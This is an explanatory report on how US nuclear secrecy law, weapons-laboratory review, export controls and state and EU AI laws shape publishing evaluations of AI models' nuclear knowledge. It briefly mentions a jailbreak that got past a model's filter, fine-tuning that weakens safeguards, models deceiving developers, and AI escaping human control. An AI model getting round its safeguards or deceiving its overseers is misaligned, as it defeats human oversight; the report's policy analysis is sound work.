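Publishing only aggregate results protects the individual answers but hides the pattern of mistakes. A model that scores 70% might get everything right except one indispensable step, or it might make mistakes throughout, and the two cases would have very different consequences for a weapons programme. Scores for a few broad subjects show slightly more of the pattern, but scores for very narrow subjects bring back the problem of the nearly perfect score. The researcher can always publish the number of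 questions and the margin of error.

She could also publish the results but withhold the questions. This keeps the questions out of future models' training data, so the test stays useful for longer, but readers cannot check whether the questions were ambiguous or too easy. To show that she did not change them after seeing the results, she could publish a cryptographic hash of the file beforehand. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the file. She would still want an independent reviewer to read the questions, because the hash would not show whether they were any good.

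Section 2274 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code covers communication to "any individual or person", so it can apply to giving Restricted Data to one colleague for private review as well as to posting it online. The purpose and the recipient would affect what a researcher had reason to believe about how the data would be used, and a trusted reviewer is much less likely to cause harm. The researcher should still send the reviewer only what the review requires.

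Anthropic and NNSA used several of these methods in their work on the filter, including private review and aggregate results. This let Anthropic publish a result about a very sensitive subject, but nobody else can rebuild the test from what it released.

DOE review works best while the study is still a plan. The researcher could describe the subjects and the proposed form of the results without the answers, and ask how to submit the eventual paper. Waiting until the paper is finished is riskier, since the government sued *The Progressive* nine days after Day sent DOE the draft. A plan gives officials less to object to, though they may be unable to say much about results that do not exist yet.

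Apart from the delay, early review could distort the published evidence. If officials cleared the reassuring studies and objected to the alarming ones, readers would conclude that models were safer than they are. DOE staff may share a review's findings only with the person who submitted the document, so other scientists would not learn from them that a study was missing. A researcher can guard against this by publicly registering a short outline of the study before submitting anything, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Others will then at least know to ask why if the results never appear.

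## AI research inside the nuclear weapons laboratories

Outside researchers can, in practice, choose whether to show DOE a paper before publishing it, but employees of the three nuclear weapons laboratories cannot. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear explosives, Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon, and private contractors run all three for NNSA. The laboratories do a lot of AI research, some of it on classified computers, so their staff regularly have to work out which findings about a model they can release.

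### How a paper leaves a laboratory

At Los Alamos, an author uploads the finished paper to an internal review system and names two reviewers, a derivative classifier and a line manager. Templeton (2021), in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*, tells authors that one person cannot fill both roles. The laboratory's Classification Office then checks the paper itself and assigns a number beginning with LA-UR, for "Los Alamos–Unlimited Release". Historical photographs and films go through much the same process. Templeton gives the example of a video of Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's first director, drinking a martini.

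Derivative classifiers may review only subjects they know. Sinkula (2018), in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, describes them as almost always senior scientists or engineers, who must pass a test every two years. When they read a document, they consider what someone could infer from it as well as what it states.

Some papers skip Classification Office review because they are in subject areas that the laboratory has designated as unclassified. A paper on training neural networks faster might qualify, but one on the weapons information a model can produce almost certainly would not. Computer code must meet additional DOE requirements before release.

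According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified*, staff must request a formal Information Review before releasing anything to the public or to Congress. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, researchers need approval for unlimited distribution before they put data on one of the lab's sharing systems. Scientific datasets too big for the usual review system go through the one for software, according to the lab's *Review and release large datasets*.

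These rules can also apply to people who have never worked at a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory requires review of work done elsewhere if any of its staff are co-authors, and of work that someone began there and finished after leaving. A university team's AI paper therefore needs the laboratory's review if a Los Alamos physicist is a co-author.

None of the three laboratories appears to publish how many papers it reviews or how long a review takes. The nearest official figures come from the Department of Energy's intelligence office, which reviews personal writing by people the department has given access to classified intelligence. In its *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process*, the office asks authors to allow up to 30 days, or 90 for longer works. Any other agency consulted has 15 days to reply, which can add to the total. An author has 60 days to appeal a refusal. These times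 are only a rough guide to the laboratories' own reviews, but they suggest that an author with a conference deadline should start early.

### When a reviewer finds a problem

If a classifier finds classified information in a draft on an ordinary computer, it is a security incident as well as an obstacle to publication. The classifier marks the document, and the laboratory's security team may have to find out where else it went. A classifier who isn't qualified to decide whether a draft is classified must pass it to someone who is.

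An author at Los Alamos who disagrees with a classification decision would normally start with the classifier and then appeal to the Classification Office, though she can also write directly to DOE. Sandia tells employees that they have a "responsibility" to challenge a decision they think is wrong. Sinkula warns classifiers that classifying too much is also a mistake, and that they can be penalized for doing it deliberately or negligently.

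Even so, a reviewer has more to fear from releasing a secret. *Sandia's Very Expensive Lesson* (King, 2016) describes a presentation that several classifiers at Sandia and DOE had seen before anyone realised it was classified. Reviewers later disagreed about how many slides were classified, with counts ranging from 11 to 21. Part of the subject lay outside DOE's field, and Sandia had struggled to find a classifier who understood it. An AI paper could easily have the same problem, since a plutonium expert may not know what someone could extract from a neural network.

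Sandia then had to find every copy, so it searched 146 million files and found 31 more. When the government accused it of a violation, Sandia replied that the information had been in the public domain for three decades, so the disclosure could not have harmed national security. The government rejected this argument, and Sandia gave in. According to a news report reproduced in King's slides, two weapons laboratories were fined nearly a million dollars in total for lapses that included revealing weapon design information in public presentations.

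The case suggests that showing information was already on the internet may not satisfy a laboratory reviewer. Sandia could at least search its own servers for copies, but such a search would be little help after a mistaken release of model weights.

### What a clearance costs a researcher

An AI researcher who wants to see classified test results needs a security clearance and a "need to know" the particular information. She takes on some duties for as long as she holds the clearance and others for life.

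The temporary duties are mostly intrusive paperwork. Sandia National Laboratories' *SEC150* (2023), a briefing for new clearance holders, lists events they must report, including foreign travel, arrests, marriage, bankruptcy and financial windfalls.

The lifelong duties have more effect on her research. She must keep protecting what she learned, and under the no-comment policy she cannot confirm or correct public claims about it. Section 2277, the offence for insiders, may also apply to her. If her access includes classified intelligence, the Department of Energy will expect to review her relevant writing for the rest of her life, including novels, CVs and social media posts. The intelligence office accepts only complete, final texts, so she could not use it to clear a study plan. These rules do not cover everyone who sees Restricted Data, so she should ask exactly what kind of access she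 is accepting.

Suppose a researcher has spent several years publishing open tests of what models know about nuclear physics. She accepts a clearance and learns from NNSA's classified results that one popular model is unexpectedly good at a particular task. The following year she designs another open test. If she includes that task, she may reveal that it matters. If she leaves it out, she lets secret information shape a public study without her readers knowing. She may not even be sure which of her ideas came from those results.

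She can reduce the problem by saving dated copies of her notes and questions before she gets access, as evidence of what she already knew. A team could also have uncleared people write its public studies, just as Morland and his editors chose to remain uncleared in 1979. But the team's cleared and uncleared members would then have to be careful even in casual conversation, for the same reason that Livermore kept its Nth Country physicists away from the weapons designers.

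Accepting a security clearance makes more sense for someone who can act on the results without publishing them. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that, under the company's agreement with the laboratories, some of its cleared researchers were to review proposed uses of its models and advise on AI safety. They could persuade a laboratory to change a risky project or OpenAI to fix a model. A clearance makes much less sense for an independent researcher, whose influence depends on what she can say publicly.

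### From open computers to classified ones

The laboratories began with fairly ordinary uses of AI. After employees raised concerns about sensitive data, Sandia built a private version of ChatGPT with Microsoft's help and gave it to staff in May 2024, the Albuquerque Journal reported.

The more ambitious project was on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three laboratories share. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models there. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* named "o1 or another o-series model", and by August the machine was running o3.

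Between those dates, Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network. In its first year, scientists had used the machine for open research on subjects such as new materials and the treatment of disease. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would now use the machine to study national security problems, including how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. The move also affected what users could publish. Under Sandia's rules, for example, anything processed on a classified system keeps the marking of the most sensitive information it might contain until a classifier has reviewed it, and data can leave only through an authorised transfer point. A model test that would produce an ordinary file on an open computer could therefore produce a classified working paper on a secret one.

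A newer system will bring more AI work into classified computing. On 30 June 2026, NNSA announced its Secret Restricted Data cloud, built with Amazon, as the first authorised to process such data across the whole organisation. The cloud is meant to connect NNSA's laboratories, factories and other sites, which can use it for simulation, engineering and data analysis.

The cloud is due to host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories will lead 13 Genesis projects, on subjects including fusion energy and nuclear fuel. Some information on both subjects is classified, but NNSA has not announced which projects will run in the new cloud.

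Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, described his part in Genesis as running "the dark side of that". He also said the government could no longer set the pace in AI and had to keep up with industry, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. If the weapons laboratories depend on commercial models, they have reasons beyond public safety to find out how those models fail.

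### Models that learn from secret data

A model can use a secret document without learning from it. If a physicist gives o3 a classified report and asks for a summary, the report influences that conversation but does not change the model's weights. Training on the report does change the weights, so the model may later reproduce the information for somebody else.

Si Hammond, who directs NNSA's advanced computing programme, said the agency would need a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". He was quoted in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), which introduced a prototype called Chandler.

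The laboratories built Chandler by federated learning, which lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each laboratory trains its own copy on its own documents and sends the resulting weights to a server. The server averages them and sends the average back for another round. If the three contributions count equally, then for every weight *w*:

*w*(new) = [*w*(Sandia) + *w*(Los Alamos) + *w*(Livermore)] ÷ 3

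The documents stay at each laboratory, but the model weights carry some information about them. Each laboratory knows its own weights and the average, so it can work out the sum of the other two laboratories' weights. That sum reveals far less than the files would, but *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared updates can leak sensitive information, as can a model's outputs and even its performance figures. The three laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding before they exchanged weights, even though all three belong to NNSA.

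The team tested the method on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public scientific papers. It then turned to the laboratories' own data, starting with about 150 million tokens at Sandia (Carlson, 2026, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*). Kotevska and colleagues report that the laboratories have since used the system on classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, to train models on "proprietary data". They do not say whether this included Restricted Data. It would be surprising if it never did, since Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the goal as models for "ND applications", which presumably means nuclear deterrence.

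| | Model that only reads Restricted Data | Model trained on Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged by the data | May contain the data in a form nobody can read directly |
| Outputs | Can reveal what the user supplied | Can reveal what the user never supplied and may have no right to see |
| Interpretability results | Mostly concern the original model, unless the examples are classified | Can reveal what was in the training data |

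The weights of a model trained on Restricted Data would almost certainly stay classified. A derivative classifier can review a paper line by line, but no one can read 70 billion numbers and certify that they contain no secret. Even if each number is harmless on its own, the Keystone Principle, as Sinkula describes it, forbids dividing classified information into pieces that are all unclassified.

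The retrained weights are more revealing because Carlson's team started with models such as Meta's Llama 3, whose original weights are public. Anyone who obtained the retrained weights could subtract the public ones to see exactly what the laboratories' training had changed. Extracting readable facts from that difference would be difficult, but a laboratory could hardly guarantee that no one would ever do it.

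A reviewer can handle individual outputs much more easily, because an answer is a document like any other. But a user might receive an answer she isn't entitled to see. Someone with a clearance may need to know about one part of a weapon but not another, and a model trained on both could combine them without warning. The laboratories can restrict the whole model to people entitled to all of its training data, which would exclude many of its intended users, or train separate models for separate groups. Filters might also help, but a filter that occasionally fails is a poor way to protect nuclear secrets. Sandia Lab News says the team wants the model to understand its data without memorising or replicating it. That would prevent verbatim copying but not paraphrases, which would still be secret.

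Interpretability results would need case-by-case review. A finding that the model stores factual knowledge mainly in its middle layers discloses nothing about weapons. A labelled list of the concepts found in the model might show what the classified documents discuss, and a probe that recognises true technical statements would be worse. Membership inference, a common privacy test, estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. If researchers ran it on a claim from a public website and reported a match, they would be telling readers that the claim probably appears in the government's secret files, which is close to the confirmation that the no-comment policy forbids.

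A research team could avoid much of this by publishing only its method, tested on a model trained on public papers. Readers would not know whether the method works as well on weapons data.

### The Pentagon's plan

The clearest published terms for training commercial models on secrets come from the Department of Defense. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays a March 2026 report that the department was discussing secure data centres where companies could train military versions of their models. The companies' models already answered questions about classified material but had not been trained on it. Two months later, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks, though using a model there does not require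 training it on secrets.

Under the plan, the company would supply a copy of its model and the department would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a clearance. This could leave a developer unable to inspect a version of its own model that had been trained further. Such training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the developer's published safety tests might no longer apply to the version the military was using.

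The Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. This is good security, and it could also produce results that researchers are free to publish.

Restricted Data would make the same arrangement harder to undo. Most of the Pentagon's material, such as surveillance reports, is probably national security information, so a model trained on it might become releasable as the classification expires. Restricted Data has no expiry date, so someone would have to declassify every restricted fact the model might contain, or somehow show that it contains none. In practice, the laboratory would probably keep the weights classified until it destroyed them.

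### Whether the laboratories should do the testing

The best argument for testing AI models at the weapons laboratories is that the laboratories, unlike outside groups, have the experts and classified data needed to mark the hardest answers. Their staff also know which mistakes would stop a real weapons programme.

Laboratory scientists can also make useful public statements about models in general terms. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the Chandler project, said that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because they have not been trained on the laboratories' data. This is some reassurance that chatbots did not have the contents of the secret archive in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the danger to the public, since a model that is useless to an experienced weapons engineer could still help a beginner.

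The argument against relying on the laboratories is that outsiders learn little from them. Sandia National Laboratories has disclosed that it and Livermore carried out a red-teaming pilot on biosafety with the government's AI Safety Institute, in response to Biden's October 2024 memorandum. Sandia described the pilot as successful, but its short notice doesn't include scores or explain what the testers learned. Los Alamos likewise says in an announcement that earlier work with OpenAI "improved AI safety", but gives no results there. Such notices show that the laboratories do safety work, but don't include enough detail for other scientists to build on it.

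The federated learning project shows that the laboratories can release much more when the subject is a method. Carlson published the models used, training times, the size of Sandia's initial dataset and a list of technical failures. Kotevska and colleagues later recommended checking, before anything leaves a site, whether the model, its outputs or its performance figures would reveal protected information. The performance charts came from the unclassified experiments. An AI developer with no connection to nuclear weapons could use this research to protect medical records.

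Some people can still read a finding that stays classified. OSTI's *About Classified & UCNI STI* (2024) explains that DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information can store classified papers, data and software up to the level of Secret Restricted Data. Another cleared scientist with a need to know could find a flawed evaluation there and correct it. This is a form of peer review, but the reviewers all work within the same system, and an AI developer without cleared staff might never learn that its model had failed.

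## Other laws that restrict or require disclosure of nuclear AI findings

A finding that contains no Restricted Data can still be illegal to send to a colleague abroad, because other laws and contracts restrict unclassified nuclear information. But California, New York and the European Union require large AI developers to disclose what they know about their models' dangers, including nuclear ones. A company may therefore have to report on a test while keeping parts of it secret.

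### Unclassified information that DOE controls

Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1981, requires the Secretary of Energy to prohibit the unauthorised dissemination of certain unclassified information about nuclear defence programmes. This information, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, covers the design of nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them, and weapon information that DOE has already declassified.

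Declassified weapon information can usually be published, but the Secretary can still restrict it if its release could significantly increase the likelihood that someone will make a nuclear weapon illegally, or steal or sabotage nuclear material. Any restriction must be the minimum needed. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises statutes, the civil penalty is up to $100,000 per violation. A wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

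Section 148 is less of a concern for an independent researcher than it first appears, because DOE's regulation under it, part 1017 of Title 10, applies only to government information and exempts basic scientific information. A researcher who uses a model to work out a weakness in a weapons plant from public maps has not disclosed government information, but if a laboratory lends her a controlled document to test the model with, the transcript may contain some of it. According to the text in FindLaw's *Dissemination of unclassified information*, a court can review whether the section applies. DOE's rule on privately generated Restricted Data has no such provision.

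### Exports of nuclear technology

DOE's rules in 10 CFR part 810 control the technology Americans transfer and the assistance they give to foreign nuclear programmes, including civilian ones. The rules cover activities such as building reactors, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Explaining the technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a transfer. DOE has authorised in advance most kinds of civilian reactor assistance to a list of friendly countries, but help with enrichment or reprocessing needs the Secretary of Energy's specific approval for any country.

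The Commerce Department runs the general export controls on goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Some nuclear technology is on its lists. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make a nuclear explosive. The State Department's separate rules for military items cover some equipment for designing and testing nuclear weapons, along with the related technical data.

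Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Commerce's rules have similar exemptions, which cover manuscripts submitted to a journal for publication. None of these exemptions applies to Restricted Data.

Under these exemptions, a researcher may be free to post a technical finding online but need a licence to email it to a colleague in another country if she intends to keep it private. She can also lose the fundamental research exemption by agreeing not to publish.

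| Rule | What triggers it | Whether published research is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Section 148 | Unauthorised release of controlled government information | Basic scientific information is exempt |
| Part 810 | Transferring nuclear technology to a foreign programme or person | Yes, with the results of fundamental research |
| Commerce's export controls | Sending an item abroad or releasing technology to a foreign national | Yes, if anyone can obtain it without restriction |
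| Testing agreement | Signing it | Only if the agreement allows publication |

### Nondisclosure terms in testing agreements

An agreement between an evaluator and a developer can restrict far more than any of these laws. It might cover a model's overall score, its failure on a test, or the test's existence. A breach would normally lead to a civil lawsuit or loss of access to the model rather than prison, but that may be enough to deter a small research group from publishing. The evaluator has the most bargaining power before signing, when she can ask for the right to publish an overall verdict and for a deadline on the developer's review of her paper.

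Agreements with the government are harder to judge from outside. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give agencies early access to their models under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These terms seem mainly to protect the company's property from careless officials. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised the scheme by August without publishing it, and that neither side has to release results or disclose that it took part.

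SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, prohibits developers from using contracts or other means to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It covers employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. But the law could not authorise an employee to give the attorney general Restricted Data. If the danger involved a model's sensitive answer about nuclear weapons, the employee should describe the problem in general terms or take it to a federal official who is allowed to receive the details.

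### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026

The government can use export controls against an AI model within days of its release, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States.

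According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Anthropic understood that a report of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, had prompted the order. The report came from Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models on its cloud. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a security executive who organised an open letter against the order, said that Amazon had got past a filter that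 rival models didn't have (*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Hendrix, 2026).

The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two sources of authority in the letter. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because of the risk of military intelligence use in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world.

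He also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because releasing machine-readable software to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export either, even though a determined engineer might reconstruct its source code.

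The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. One of Anthropic's customers had sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any known ruling on whether the order was lawful. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export bureau told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

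Lutnick's order concerned hacking, but the government could make a stronger case over nuclear knowledge. Just Security notes that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, a power it has used fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. That theory would fit a detailed answer about enrichment equipment better than it fit the order, which named whole models rather than specific answers.

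This matters to the researcher because the government acted on someone else's safety finding. If she privately reports that a model's nuclear safeguards fail, the developer may fix them, or officials may take the model away from millions of people before anyone has checked her work. She should say how much of the model's answer is already public and whether other models give the same answer. Anthropic and Stamos made both arguments in June, but only after the models had gone offline.

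### Government tests that may leave out nuclear risks

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had ordered a more systematic process for assessing new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and their developers may then offer the government early access. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that do not take part may still find it harder to win government contracts.

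The published criteria do not include nuclear knowledge. In comments published by IAPS, a policy institute, Brianna Rosen said the government should consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when it decides which models to cover. She worried that officials would otherwise notice other dangers only after they had appeared.

No public document up to October 2026 appears to make that change. That month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still described the scheme as an assessment of cyber capabilities. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists the same three subjects as the focus of the voluntary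 tests run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes nuclear tests.

The gap may exist because NNSA already has the experts and the classified facilities. But its testing of Claude is voluntary, and under these schemes the public has no assurance that anyone with access to Restricted Data will test other developers' models.

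### The proposal to classify AI research

Some people want AI research itself to be kept secret, much as nuclear research is. Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which government agencies could classify research on building advanced AI, including work done by private companies and universities. Anyone who published classified research could face penalties like those for publishing other classified information. They present the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent and compare computer chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science.

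They argue that controlling finished models isn't enough. If an American company must get approval to release a dangerous model, but its researchers can publish the method for making one, somebody else can follow the method. Governments have often waited for a disaster before legislating, but that may be too late for a technology that could escape human control.

They also cite the decision by physicists in the United States in 1940 to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. This is good evidence that keeping one result secret can slow a rival. It is weaker evidence for a law, because the physicists withheld the result voluntarily. It is also weaker evidence for permanent secrecy, because the delay mattered only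 during the war.

Mark and Scher are less persuasive when they point out that no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon. They admit that secrecy's role may be indirect. Plutonium and enriched uranium are very hard to get, and that alone could explain most of this absence. AI has no equally scarce ingredient. Chips are expensive, but companies around the world rent them out by the hour.

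The legal objections are serious too, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. Academic research has strong constitutional protection, so a ban on publishing it would face the same demanding test as an order against a newspaper. A general fear that AI may one day become uncontrollable would be hard to present as proof of immediate harm. Agencies would also need a new statute, because courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Even with a statute, rulemaking might take longer than the research it was meant to control.

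Drawing the boundary would be at least as difficult as it was in 1945, when Senator McMahon tried to separate basic science from technical know-how. Safety researchers use many of the same methods as people who make models more capable. A technique for identifying the information a model contains can help its developer remove dangerous information or train a better model. If Congress copied the words "all data" from the Atomic Energy Act, it would make a great deal of safety research secret by default, including findings that show a commercial product is dangerous.

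Secrecy would also achieve less than it did in 1946, when the government owned nearly everything needed for nuclear work and few countries were close behind. Stamos told Hendrix that a Chinese company had just released an open-weight model almost as good at many programming tasks as one of Anthropic's leading models. An American classification rule could not stop foreign laboratories from publishing. The case for classification is therefore strongest for a specific discovery that rivals don't have and that would be dangerous soon after they got it.

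### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

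The catastrophic risks covered by the law include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a nuclear weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the law doesn't specify a test for this risk or how difficult the test's questions should be. A company could probably comply with a short summary of a weak test, if the summary was honest and the company had followed its own framework.

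California also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Federal law is stricter, because published facts may still be Restricted Data and an original combination of them may be a new secret. A model's answer could therefore pose no catastrophic risk under California law and still contain Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act.

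Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But a company without approved storage could not lawfully keep a version containing Restricted Data for five years, and readers might infer from a note reading "nuclear results removed for national security" that the model had done well. A developer could make that inference harder by using the same wording for every model, whatever the result.

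SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose NNSA tells a company in confidence that its model gives dangerously good answers about nuclear weapons. The company can't publish that finding, but it can't truthfully write that its tests found nothing to worry about. It would have to leave the subject out, say that it can't discuss it, or delay the release while it fixes the model, which is the only option that would help the public much.

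California's incident reports are less useful for spotting dangerous knowledge. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include actual harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A worrying result on a test of a model's nuclear knowledge would not normally qualify. However, large developers must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

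New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's approach closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. As in California, their main duty on nuclear risk will be to publish a framework and follow it.

The European Union asks for more detail, but much of it goes to officials rather than the public. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Developers must evaluate such models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for every such model, and to give the AI Office a report that includes samples of the model's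 answers.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A risk framework and summaries of results | Similar to California | Summaries, where needed to reduce systemic risk |
| What officials receive | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Detailed model reports and incident reports |
| What a developer may withhold for security | Material whose release would harm national security or break federal law | Similar to California | From model reports under the code, what national security law requires it to withhold |

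### Why Restricted Data cannot go to a foreign regulator

Samples of a model's answers help a regulator understand what a score means, but they are also the part of a nuclear evaluation most likely to contain Restricted Data. If a company sent samples containing such data to regulators in Brussels, it would be communicating the data to foreign officials, and American prosecutors could argue that the company had reason to believe a foreign nation would gain an advantage.

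Section 2274 makes no exception for regulators. A jury might find it persuasive that the AI Office wants to reduce danger rather than build weapons, but the company would struggle to show that nobody in 27 member states could use the information. France has nuclear weapons, and its experts might already know the fact in question, but that wouldn't make it lawful for an American company to tell them.

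The Atomic Energy Act lets the President authorise sharing some Restricted Data, under formal agreements, with other nations or with a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs. NATO is such an organisation, but the EU is not. Britain has had an agreement with the United States on nuclear weapons information since 1958, but only the two governments can use it, so it doesn't permit a private company to email a transcript to Britain's AI Security Institute.

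The code of practice addresses this problem by letting companies redact their model reports where national security law requires it. A company could still tell the AI Office that it had arranged a government test, describe its safeguards and provide results from questions based on textbooks. If European officials needed more, they would have to ask the American government for an unclassified verdict, which they could not easily check.

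### Whether the Atomic Energy Act overrides state laws

Zhang and Henderson question whether states can regulate this subject at all. They consider SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have held developers liable for mass-casualty events involving their models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress sometimes takes over a whole field so that states cannot add rules. Zhang and Henderson argue that Congress may have done this for the risks of nuclear information, because the Atomic Energy Act already restricts such information and lacks a savings clause, which would preserve state law.

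That last point is doubtful. Section 274 of the Act covers cooperation with the states, and subsection (k) says that nothing in the section affects their authority to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". This shows that Congress did not exclude the states from everything nuclear, though it doesn't settle what they can do about information. Four Supreme Court cases show the limits more clearly.

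In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. It held that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers given to the states. But it upheld the ban because California's purpose was economic, to avoid relying on power stations that might become very expensive or have to close.

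This is the best of the four cases for Zhang and Henderson. California wrote SB 53 to protect people from catastrophes, so it could not defend the law as an economic measure. But the field the Court meant was the radiation safety of nuclear plants and materials, and AI developers handle neither. The Court added in *English v. General Electric* (1990) that a state law falls within that field only if it directly and substantially affects radiological safety decisions by people who build or run nuclear facilities, and a duty to publish a report about a chatbot does not do that.

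*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) makes the argument against SB 1047 look even weaker. Karen Silkwood, a worker at an Oklahoma plutonium plant, was contaminated before she died in a car crash. Her estate sued the plant's operator under state law, and a jury awarded compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar the punitive award, because Congress had expected injured people to keep using state courts. If a state can punish a plutonium plant's operator for contaminating someone, it can probably also make an AI developer pay for a disaster its model helped cause.

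In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three. The mining company argued that the state's real concern was radiation from later processing, which federal law controls. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to search for hidden motives and looked at what the state had regulated. Three others agreed with the result but not with everything he wrote about motive. The case therefore favours state AI laws, since they regulate making and releasing software, but their defenders have no majority opinion to rely on.

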